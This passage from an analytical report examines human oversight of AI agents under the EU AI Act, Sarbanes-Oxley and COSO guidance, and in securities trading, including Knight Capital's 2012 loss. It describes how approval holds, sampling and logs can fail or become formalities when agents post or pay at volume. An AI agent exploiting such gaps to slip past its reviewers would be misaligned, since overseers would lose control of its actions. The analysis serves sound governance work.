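The same company may have a second agent that approves purchase orders after checking them against budgets and suppliers' offers. It normally falls outside the high-risk category, because buying goods from companies is not one of the uses in Annex III. Where Annex III refers to evaluating natural persons, the European Commission's draft excludes systems that assess only companies. Software that evaluates tenders stays outside the category even if a bidder is self-employed, as long as it judges the offer and does not in effect select or exclude the person. An agent that ranks freelance designers by their reliability would be high-risk.

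The amount of money involved doesn't determine whether the high-risk rules apply, because the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The rules cover using AI to reject one applicant for a summer job but not to place a €5 million order for steel, since a company that overpays for steel mainly harms itself. A buyer that wants sign-off on purchase orders must therefore have another reason, such as accounting rules or fear of fraud.

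The Act could still affect purchasing agents indirectly. If a vendor markets a general agent platform for almost any task, the European Commission's draft would treat the platform's intended purpose as including high-risk uses unless the vendor clearly and consistently excludes them. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude them. Such a vendor might build oversight controls and logs into the whole platform. Customers who run purchasing agents on it would then get these features too, though Article 26 would not require them to use them.

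Engineers have meanwhile used purchasing to show how a program could carry out Article 14. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, describes a design that translates legal duties into checks on an agent's actions. Besanson interprets "effective oversight" of a purchasing agent as a hold on large orders. The company chooses a threshold of €50,000 and a time limit of 600 seconds, with advice from its lawyers and the managers responsible. The design then works as follows:

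1. Before the agent acts, the software tests whether the action would create a purchase order of €50,000 or more.
2. If so, it suspends the order and sends it to a group of procurement managers.
3. A manager approves, refuses or changes the order. The software tests a changed order again before releasing it.
4. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the software refuses the order.
5. The software records each action, the checks it applied, their results and the people and agents responsible.

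In the fourth step, the software refuses an order if no manager responds within 600 seconds. If it approved the order instead, oversight would fail whenever the managers were busiest. The drawback of refusal is that legitimate orders may lapse.

Besanson uses a standard queueing formula to show how quickly this can happen. The average wait before a manager starts on an order is

W = P / (cμ − λ),

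where λ is the number of orders arriving per hour, c the number of managers, μ the number of orders that each can decide per hour, and P the probability that an order has to wait. The formula assumes that orders arrive at random and never lapse. Suppose two managers each spend an average of five minutes on an order, so that together they can decide 24 an hour. With 12 large orders an hour, the average wait is about 100 seconds. With 20 an hour, it is more than 11 minutes, which exceeds the limit.

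The company can then hire more managers, raise the threshold or accept more refusals. It is easier for the managers to spend one minute on each order instead of five, which cuts the wait to about two seconds. Every order then has an approval and a complete record, but gets only a fifth of the review time. A strict deadline can thus lead managers to approve orders with less real checking, particularly if colleagues complain about refusals.

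In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, the design allowed no violations of its hard limits as long as its tests identified violations exactly. The simulation tested the software under controlled assumptions and does not estimate how a real purchasing department would perform. Besanson also built a program that compares an agent's record with the company's declared rules. It can detect that an order skipped the hold, but not that a manager approved an order without comparing any prices.

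Besanson attributes the €50,000 rule to Article 14, although the paper's list of high-risk areas does not include procurement. The example therefore demonstrates a technique, and a company that adopts it for ordinary purchases does so voluntarily.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every action to a person for review "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose" because of the volume of requests. They propose that software examine the sequence of actions first and call in a person only when a rule requires it, showing that person the relevant earlier steps. Kaptein and Khan have a commercial interest in this argument because their company, Kyvvu, develops this kind of software.

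They are probably right about the Act's purpose, but they read too much into its wording. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and Article 26 requires the deployer to support them. A reviewer with a thousand requests a day arguably has neither the time nor the support this implies. Proving that would be harder, because an authority would want to know how long the reviewer spent on each request, and Article 12 does not expressly require a log of that.

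### Missing standards and few inspectors

A harmonised standard could make these duties more specific. Under the Act, a system that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing prEN 18229-1, a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The harmonised standards that providers were waiting for were not ready when the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. A standard can specify what a provider should log and how to design a screen for reviewers, but it is less likely to specify how many cases an employer may give each reviewer.

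Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission was due to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems are high-risk, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version at the end of 2026, though the amended Act gives it until August 2027. These guidelines cover only classification, so they can help a buyer work out whether the rules cover its agent, but not what its reviewers would have to do. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guide to Article 14.

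Providers of hiring systems and most other systems in Annex III carry out the required assessment themselves before sale, without an outside body having to examine the product. National market surveillance authorities can investigate later, and breaches of the provider's or deployer's duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the amendment, found that several member states had yet to appoint authorities.

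According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise a model developer's own hiring agent, while a national authority would normally supervise a rival agent that another company built on the same model.

### The 2026 amendment

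The EU adopted the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI), about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. The duties for uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The requirements in Article 14 did not change, but a more general duty to train staff became weaker. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. This duty also covers a clerk who reviews an AI purchasing agent's work, because it is not limited to high-risk systems.

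Orrick explains that a system sold before the new date will come under the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for private buyers. The rule applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers, according to Osborne Clarke's text of the definitions. An employer that keeps using an unmodified older hiring agent would therefore have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer.

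How long this protection lasts depends on what counts as a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Vendors regularly replace the language model inside an agent, and a new model could easily change how well people can oversee the agent. But an agent sold before the deadline may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no original plan to compare the change with. Until authorities or courts settle how the definition applies to these agents, vendors have a reason to sell before December 2027 and to describe later changes as routine.

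The main argument for the delay is that companies could not reasonably meet requirements whose details were missing. According to the website *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the stated reason is the lack of harmonised standards and of designated bodies for outside assessments. A provider that designed its logs in early 2026 might have had to rebuild them once the standard appeared, which small companies would have found hardest to afford. With few authorities in place, enforcement would also have varied between countries, and careful companies might have borne costs that less careful competitors avoided.

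Much of human oversight, however, does not depend on a technical standard. An employer can train a recruiter, give the recruiter authority to overrule the software and keep the logs it already has. The lack of assessment bodies matters little for hiring systems, because providers assess these systems themselves. The EU could have postponed the technical requirements and kept the deployer's duties on the original date, although deployers would then have had to oversee systems that providers had not yet designed for oversight. Instead, job applicants must wait sixteen months longer for these protections, and those screened by an unmodified older system may wait indefinitely. The delay also rewards companies that put off preparing in the hope of a later deadline.

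There is little evidence on whether buyers slowed their preparations, though legal commentators thought they might. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) called it a mistake to see the amendment as a broad pause, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* advised companies not to stop their work on high-risk systems. This advice does not show what companies did. KPMG's surveys found more companies reserving high-risk decisions for people in 2026, but they covered US companies and did not ask whether European law was the reason.

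The delay makes a better test possible. Researchers could compare European contracts for hiring agents signed before November 2025 with those signed during the postponement, using purchasing agents, which the high-risk rules never covered, as a comparison group. If demands for sign-off fell only for hiring agents, the approaching duty had probably been sustaining those demands.

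## Financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

An AI agent that orders €5 million of steel falls outside the EU's high-risk rules, but if the company that runs it has shares listed in the United States, American law on company accounts applies to the purchase. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom falsified their accounts and collapsed. The Act makes executives answer for their company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent or detect errors and fraud. These duties have applied for about two decades, so they have a history of compliance and evasion that the EU AI Act's duties lack.

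### Who certifies and who audits

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. They also state that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by people with a significant role in them. Another section makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it is false.

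Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess every year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and to publish its conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the company's accounts to report on those controls too. Only "accelerated" and "large accelerated" filers now need the auditor's report, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposal to change these rules, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Companies with less than $75 million of shares held by the public are exempt, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*, and so are many other small or newly listed companies.

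The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for these audits and inspects the firms that perform them. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing controls, defines a material weakness as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement in the accounts will not be prevented or detected. A material weakness can therefore exist before any misstatement occurs. For example, if one clerk can both create a supplier and pay it, the company may have a material weakness even if the clerk is honest, provided that the sums are large enough and no other control would catch a theft. An auditor who finds even one material weakness must normally publish an adverse opinion on the company's controls.

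These rules do not require a person to approve each payment. The PCAOB describes internal control as assurance that a company spends money only in accordance with "authorizations of management and directors", and US securities law allows these authorisations to be general or specific. A finance chief can therefore authorise a class of payments in advance, such as all invoices under $10,000 that match the order and delivery receipt. An AI agent that pays those invoices is carrying out management's decision. The company still has to show that its controls prevent other payments from being approved this way.

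### When one agent starts and approves a payment

Accountants traditionally divide the work of making a payment among several people, a practice called segregation of duties. Its basic rule is that no one person may both start a payment and approve it. One employee adds the supplier, another enters the invoice and a third releases the money. A thief then needs an accomplice, and someone else has a chance to catch an honest mistake.

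An agent with access to the whole accounting system can easily break this rule. Suppose it reads an email announcing a supplier's new bank account, then updates the supplier's record, enters the next invoice and releases the payment. If the email is forged, no second person has had a chance to catch the mistake at any step, though the audit trail may be complete and accurate.

Giving the steps to two agents formally restores the separation, but it may do little to protect the company. Two employees have different experience and each risks a job by joining in a fraud, whereas two agents built on the same language model are likely to misread the same forged email in the same way. The second check is more useful if it relies on different information, such as a telephone call to the supplier. Staff can also bypass the separation through an agent. A clerk who tells the agent to prepare a payment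 and then approves its draft has done both jobs, although the system shows two user identities. An auditor can discover this only if the audit trail records who instructed the agent.

The PCAOB accepts that small companies may have too few accounting staff to separate duties, and it has auditors judge whether the company's alternative controls are effective. A large company that replaces a dozen clerks with one AI agent has much the same problem separating duties.

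One alternative is to separate duties over the agent's settings, so that whoever can configure an agent does not also approve or review its output. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group funded by five American accounting and auditing associations, recommends this in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). COSO is particularly concerned about fraud through malicious changes to settings. The concern is justified because an employee who can raise an agent's posting limit can affect far more money than a clerk who approves one invoice at a time.

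### What a signature proves

Many of the controls that auditors test under section 404 are management review controls, in which a manager examines figures or transactions and follows up on anything that looks wrong. For example, a company's controller, or head of accounting, might compare each month's freight costs with the budget and ask about any difference above $50,000.

Auditors were not testing these reviews well in the early 2010s. Davis Polk's *Audit Committees Encouraged to Review PCAOB Concerns on Internal Control Audits* describes a significant number of deficiencies the PCAOB had observed in control audits over three years, and CFO reported that testing management review controls was one of the main problem areas. The PCAOB's staff responded with an alert to auditors in October 2013. The Center for Audit Quality, a trade body for audit firms, summarised the alert in *Select Auditing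 Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*. According to that summary, checking that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective.

The auditor has to find out what the reviewer did, and looks at:

- what the reviewer expected to see, and whether the figure is predictable enough for an unusual month to stand out;
- how large a difference has to be before the reviewer investigates, and whether the figures are detailed enough to reveal an error, since two opposite errors can cancel out in a company-wide total;
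- which differences the reviewer followed up, what steps that involved and what the reviewer concluded;
- whether the reviewer has the competence and authority to do the job, and does it consistently;
- whether the information under review is itself accurate and complete.

If an agent prepares the report that the controller reviews, the auditor has to test the controls over the report as well as the controller's review. The same applies to an agent that runs on a vendor's system. If the vendor's own audit report is based on the assumption that customers check the output, the PCAOB tells the customer's auditor to evaluate whether the customer does.

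The PCAOB ranks tests of a control from weakest to strongest: asking, observing, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking the controller is not enough on its own. The auditor also may not infer that a control works because the accounts contained no errors. If a manager approves everything from a very accurate agent, the manager's record will show no errors as long as the agent stays accurate, but the company still won't know whether the manager would catch a mistake.

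This tests human review more strictly than vendors' certificates or the EU AI Act do, because neither covers what a reviewer expected to see. It also increases the demand for records, because the auditor would want to know which of an agent's drafts the clerk questioned and what happened as a result. Software can record some of this, such as the documents the clerk opened and the fields the clerk changed. But a reviewer can write plausible notes without much thought, and an auditor who reads them months later will have trouble distinguishing them from notes on a careful review.

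### COSO's test of reliance

The SEC requires management to assess its controls against a recognised framework, and companies most often use COSO's general framework of 2013. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* dates COSO's new guidance on generative AI to 23 February 2026 and advises companies to treat it as building on that framework, not as a rulebook. Three professors, a managing director at the accounting firm EY and a finance director at Meta wrote the guidance, which has no legal force of its own.

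COSO advises companies to treat an AI system's outputs as "assertions requiring evidence rather than facts", and to require human corroboration in proportion to the risk. The amount depends on the effect of a possible error, how quickly the harm would spread, and how difficult the error would be to detect. An agent that sorts taxi receipts might need only occasional sampling. For forecasts and other judgements that matter to the accounts, COSO wants every material output to have a qualified reviewer and sources that the reviewer can check.

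Human review is only one of five methods COSO lists, and it can range from redoing all of the AI's work to sampling the exceptions. The other four are testing the system on prepared cases, comparing its output with that of another model or a fixed calculation, monitoring its output with software, and hiring an outsider to validate it. The company chooses which methods to combine, so it could follow the guidance closely and have very few approval steps.

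What the company must then prove depends on whether it relies on the AI. By COSO's definition, management does so when it depends on the system's output as part of the evidence that a financial control is well designed or works. The guidance illustrates this with journal entries, the individual postings that make up a company's accounts:

- Management relies on the AI if the system matches entries to their supporting documents and management approves the posting using only the system's output.
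- Management does not rely on it if the system suggests matches and the person responsible redoes the matching, for all items or a sample, and documents the review and approval.

A person approves the entries in both cases, but the approval by itself has no value if the approver had only the AI's answer to rely on. The PCAOB staff make this point about signatures applied to a machine's work.

### One reconciliation, two sets of evidence

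Suppose a company's bank account had 2,000 transactions in November. At the end of the month, an agent reconciles the account, which means matching each transaction to an entry in the company's books. It finds a match for 1,955. The other 45 are items nobody had recorded, such as bank charges, and the agent drafts journal entries for them.

If the controller relies on the agent's work, he or she reads its summary, sees that no difference remains and approves the entries, which takes perhaps fifteen minutes. Otherwise, an accountant goes back to the bank statement and the books, redoes the matching and compares the result with the agent's. At one minute per transaction, redoing everything takes over 33 hours, while a sample of 60 takes one hour.

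| Evidence | Controller approves from the agent's output | Accountant redoes the matching |
|---|---|---|
| About the agent | Prompt, settings and model version; results of accuracy tests | The suggested matches; fewer details of the settings |
| About the transactions | Reasons for choosing any test sample; how staff resolved the 45 exceptions | Which transactions the accountant redid and why; the bank lines and entries used |
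| About the person | Who approved, when, and what that person questioned | Who redid the work, when, with what result; follow-up of differences |

COSO calls for recording the prompt, configuration, model version, reasons for the sample and how exceptions were resolved, and for keeping enough evidence to show that the control works. The remaining entries are based on what auditors look for in any review. Producing the evidence therefore takes either staff time or documentation and testing of the agent.

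Sampling offers a cheap way out. After the accountant has redone 60 transactions, the other 1,940 still rest on the agent alone, yet COSO classes the whole control as non-reliance and says that its evidence can be proportionately lighter. If the agent gets a share p of its matches wrong, the chance that a random sample of n transactions contains at least one of the errors is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

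With an error rate of 1%, or 20 wrong matches a month, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including an error. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would need a sample of about 300, which would take five hours to check. More often than not, the accountant who checks 60 will find no errors and the company will report that it does not rely on the agent.

Sampling has a reasonable defence, since auditors use it themselves and the accountant, redoing 720 transactions over a year, would almost certainly come across an error. By then, however, most of the year's errors would already be in the accounts. The calculation also assumes that the accountant recognises every error in the sample. Automation bias makes that less likely when the accountant can see the agent's suggestion, which COSO does not ask companies to hide.

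COSO also describes a reconciliation agent that posts most entries without approval. It does so only when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no company policy, and it sends the rest to a person for approval. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a logged record and a sample check afterwards. COSO recommends full audit trails and periodic manual reconciliations for unattended postings like these, and it warns of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually automates too much.

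But a log cannot show what an agent failed to do. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, an AI process records expected expenses each month based on past invoices. When a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly bills, the process stops recording the monthly cost, so there is no entry to approve or to find in the audit trail. Staff catch the omission at the end of the month by comparing the figures with what they expected, which is a management review control as the PCAOB describes it. The company's remedies include an alert for changed billing patterns and a review by the controller in every monthly close.

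### Lighter tests for software

The PCAOB expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, as long as the company properly manages access to its systems and changes to its programs. An automated control is a check that software applies to every transaction without a person deciding, such as refusing to pay any invoice that has no matching order.

In later years the auditor can go further and use what PCAOB calls benchmarking. It works as follows:

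1. The auditor tests the automated control once and establishes a baseline.
2. Each following year, the auditor tests the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations.
3. The auditor verifies that the control itself has not changed since the baseline.
4. If all is well, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the specific tests of its operation.
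5. After a period that depends on the circumstances, the auditor establishes a new baseline.

This treatment does not extend to human reviewers, because people can be attentive one year and careless the next. An auditor can do less work on a familiar, low-risk review but still needs evidence that the person performed it. Auditors often test only one instance of an automated control, compared with 25 or more instances of a control that an employee performs daily. Replacing an approval step with a fixed rule can therefore save a company the reviewer's time and part of the audit fee.

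AI agents mostly do not qualify for benchmarking, which suits controls that auditors can trace to a defined program that rarely changes. PCAOB gives the example of purchased software whose vendor does not let customers modify the source code. COSO describes generative AI as probabilistic and dynamic, and notes that its performance can shift when a vendor releases an update. When a vendor replaces the model behind an agent, last year's test of the agent's matching is weak evidence of how well it matches this year. Deloitte also warns that "set-and-forget" does not work and recommends continuous monitoring, including of how often people override the system.

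An auditor could still test the rules around an agent once and then benchmark them. The rule in the auto-posting example, "post only if confidence is above 98%", qualifies because it is an ordinary line of code. However, the company has to keep testing whether the agent is right 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence. A spending limit or a match between invoice, order and receipt avoids this problem because it does not depend on the agent's reported confidence.

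The least expensive arrangement to audit is probably an agent that prepares transactions, fixed rules that block the bad ones and a log of everything. Human sign-off therefore has to be compared with simple, predictable software as well as with the agent. For routine payments the software may be the better choice, because it applies the same checks to every invoice. But it tests only for problems its designers foresaw. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes amounts are always positive and stops working once staff begin to post credits. An invoice can also match the order and the receipt exactly but contain a thief's bank details. For estimates, such as the likely cost of a lawsuit, no fixed rule could replace judgement.

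### What the outside audit achieves

The PCAOB's strict view of signatures matters only where an auditor has to apply it. Companies pay for their 404(b) audits, just as vendors pay for their certificates. But the audits have an advantage because the PCAOB inspects a selection of them, somewhat as independent engineers repeated the pollution measurements in Gujarat.

The US Government Accountability Office (2013) found in *Internal Controls* that companies exempt from the audit correct their published accounts more often than companies that have it. This is weak evidence of the audit's effect, since exempt companies are small and small companies tend to have weaker accounting departments anyway. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, provided better evidence of the effect of compliance by using the $75 million limit, below which companies could delay it. Compliance led small companies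 to report earnings more conservatively, but it was expensive and on balance reduced their market value.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) were more favourable to Section 404(b) in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*. They estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in future earnings because they left control weaknesses uncorrected. Investors also learned late about problems that eventually took $935 million off the companies' market value. These estimates depend on a model of how many exempt companies had undisclosed weaknesses, and the $935 million reflects delayed news more than lost value. For individual companies, the Government Accountability Office (2025) found in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption.

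Some companies avoided the duty altogether by "going dark", which means they stopped reporting to the SEC while their shares continued to trade. Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, found a surge in such companies after 2002 and attributed it largely to the Act. Many were small and struggling and wanted to save money, but in others the controlling insiders seem to have wanted less scrutiny. Share prices fell sharply when companies went dark. Other companies stayed small on purpose. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies below the $75 million limit invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders than comparable companies.

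None of these studies separates the effect of sign-off from that of the many other controls that section 404 covers. They give some support to having an outsider test a company's controls, and they suggest that if a costly requirement can be avoided, some of the companies it was meant to cover will avoid it.

### The proposals of 2026

On 19 May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the 404(b) audit, leaving only large accelerated filers subject to it. According to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026), a company would need at least $2 billion of shares in public hands at two successive annual measurements, and at least 60 consecutive months of reporting to the SEC, to qualify as a large accelerated filer. The comment period ended on 20 July.

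*ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*, from the Center for Audit Quality, cites an SEC estimate that about 60% of the companies that now need the audit would become exempt. National Law Review reports that 80.8% of roughly 6,000 companies would be outside the full rules, including those already exempt. The best argument for the plan is that these companies represent only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, so nearly all of investors' money would remain in companies that have the audit.

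Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that Congress designed the lighter rules for new companies to be temporary, and that the SEC would make them the permanent default. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) argued that more complex technology increases the need for strong controls and independent oversight. Its members have an interest in the outcome because they sell these audits, but the argument fits AI agents well. Handing reconciliations to an agent creates a new way to make errors in bulk, and under the proposal most listed companies could use such agents without an outside opinion on their controls.

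Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) notes that exempt companies would still need management's yearly assessment and an audit of their accounts. But the PCAOB lets an auditor who examines only the accounts check transactions directly instead of relying on the company's controls. Such an auditor needs records of what the company bought and paid, but has much less reason to ask whether the controller really read the agent's reconciliation. The exemption would therefore probably weaken meaningful approvals more than logs.

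Other plans would also loosen requirements. The SEC has separately proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Executives at companies that chose this would sign two certifications a year instead of four. Cohn (2026), in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, reported that the Institute of Internal Auditors opposes a plan to give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department.

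PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis also outlined plans in June to revamp the inspection of audit firms and a new standard on their quality control (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Inspections prompted the 2013 alert on signatures. If they become less thorough, auditors could go back to accepting a name and a date, even if the auditing standard stays the same.

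## Securities trading after orders stopped being approved by hand

A financial controller can still read an AI agent's reconciliation before approving it. Stockbrokers stopped reviewing most orders this way long before AI agents existed, because programs began to trade faster than people can read. Trading firms are heavily regulated and compete on speed, so their industry is the closest thing to a completed test of how such competition affects approvals.

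### From the trading floor to the order router

When exchanges had busy trading floors, several people handled a typical order. A customer telephoned a broker, a clerk passed the order on, and a trader on the floor agreed the price. Any of them could question an order that looked wrong before the trade was made. Exchanges then replaced their floors with computers that match buyers and sellers, and trading firms wrote programs to send the orders. By about 2010, high-frequency firms, whose programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, accounted for roughly half of US share trading.

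Approving orders by hand became unworkable once rival firms traded by program. A market maker, for example, offers to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.01, and earns the difference. If news moves the price to $10.05, the firm has to withdraw its old offer before somebody buys at $10.01. A person takes a few seconds to read and approve a new price, but a rival's program can buy at the old one in less than a thousandth of a second. A market maker that kept the approval step would lose money every time the price moved.

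Volume alone would also rule out approval by hand. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators' central database recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, including quotes, changes and cancellations. That is about 611 billion per trading day. If only one event in ten thousand needed approval, at ten seconds each, the US markets would need about 26,000 people working without a break from the opening bell to the close.

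The law did little to preserve approval by hand. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires a qualified supervisor to review a firm's transactions, but the review can follow the trade, and the firm may concentrate on the riskiest transactions. Trading therefore shows how competition affects an approval step that rested mostly on custom. If a statute had required approval, the practice might have lasted longer, or firms might have moved the business to where the statute did not apply.

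### Limits that software checks

In November 2010, the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. Some customers had been sending orders under a broker's identification without passing through the broker's own checks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against one such broker, sets out what the rule requires:

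- The broker needs controls that stop orders from taking a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit.
- It needs controls that stop orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.
- It must keep a written description of these controls.
- It must review at least once a year whether they work, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

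The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of the limits, so a customer cannot raise its own. Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million, holds shares worth $7 million and has $2 million of orders waiting. The software should reject a new order for $1.5 million before it reaches the exchange, without a person making the decision, as with an automated control in accounting.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

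Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Market Access Rule had applied to it for just over a year when a faulty software installation cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the fault through several steps:

1. Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. An old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers.
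2. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The software reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers.
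4. When the programme opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

The router generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion of unwanted short positions.

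Approving each order would not have been a good defence even if people could have kept up. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, and nearly 1,500 were made every second. A reviewer who opened one would probably have seen a small, ordinary order from a real customer. The fault was that the orders were repeated, which a reviewer checking them one at a time could miss. Kaptein and colleagues identify the same weakness in approving an agent's steps individually.

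An automatic limit would have worked much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

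People had several chances to prevent the loss, none of which involved approving an order. A second technician could have compared the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure for this check, and the SEC concluded that one could have prevented the event. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally review them.

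Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had people monitoring the system who could intervene, which could satisfy the oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. This oversight failed because they did not understand what they were seeing or know when to disconnect the system.

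Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to note that controls existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certification without noticing that, because of a drafting mistake, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. Much of this is means–ends decoupling, since people carried out the reviews and signed the forms without finding the danger.

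Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's trading loss, so other brokers had much more reason to fear a similar loss than a similar fine. As with invoice fraud, self-interest may explain much of the later demand for controls. But in 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, and other investors bought or sold at those prices. A broker that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on preventing such orders.

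### Approval of releases and limits

The EU's algorithmic trading rules under MiFID II, its securities markets law, have applied since January 2018 and address several of the faults at Knight. A firm must test a trading algorithm before using it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its release and any substantial update. The firm must have a kill function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Both the trader in charge and independent risk staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Every year the firm must assess its compliance in a report that internal audit checks and senior management approves.

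To prevent runaway repetition, one EU limit requires a firm's system to disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions. A designated employee must then switch it back on, so a person still gives approval, but only after software has detected a problem and stopped the trading. The US rule does not mention software releases as the EU rules do, but the SEC still treated Knight's careless installation as a violation, reasoning that controls cannot be reasonably designed if nobody checks what goes onto the servers.

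Employees also still approve orders by hand in exceptional cases. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) distinguishes hard blocks, which reject an order, from soft blocks, which hold an order above a threshold until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA recommends that the employee record the reason for releasing an order and that a supervisor later review those reasons separately.

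Most human judgement now goes into the limits themselves, and brokers can neglect limits as easily as orders. Among the faults that FINRA reports are:

- limits that are unreasonable for the firm's business;
- changes to limits during the day without prior approval or a recorded justification;
- temporary increases that never return to their original value;
- reliance on limits set by an exchange or vendor, without the broker understanding how they work;
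- yearly reviews with no record of which systems and limits the firm examined.

FINRA does not say how many firms are behind each finding, so these faults may be common or rare. They do show how approval can become a formality when people approve limits instead of individual orders. Suppose a trader asks, ten minutes before the market closes, to have a customer's limit raised from $10 million to $50 million. The risk manager has little time and an impatient colleague. If the manager agrees and nobody lowers the limit that evening, the software will let through the customer's orders up to $50 million the next day.

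When people approve changes to limits instead of individual orders, they can examine each change properly, because they might see three a day rather than three million orders. But a careless decision now affects far more trades.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail and its bill

Record-keeping also grew over the same period. For decades, regulators investigated trading by sending brokers questionnaires on blue paper. They replaced these with electronic requests in the late 1980s. Settlements with the SEC in 1996 and 2000 then led to separate audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), citing markets that had become faster, more electronic and more dispersed.

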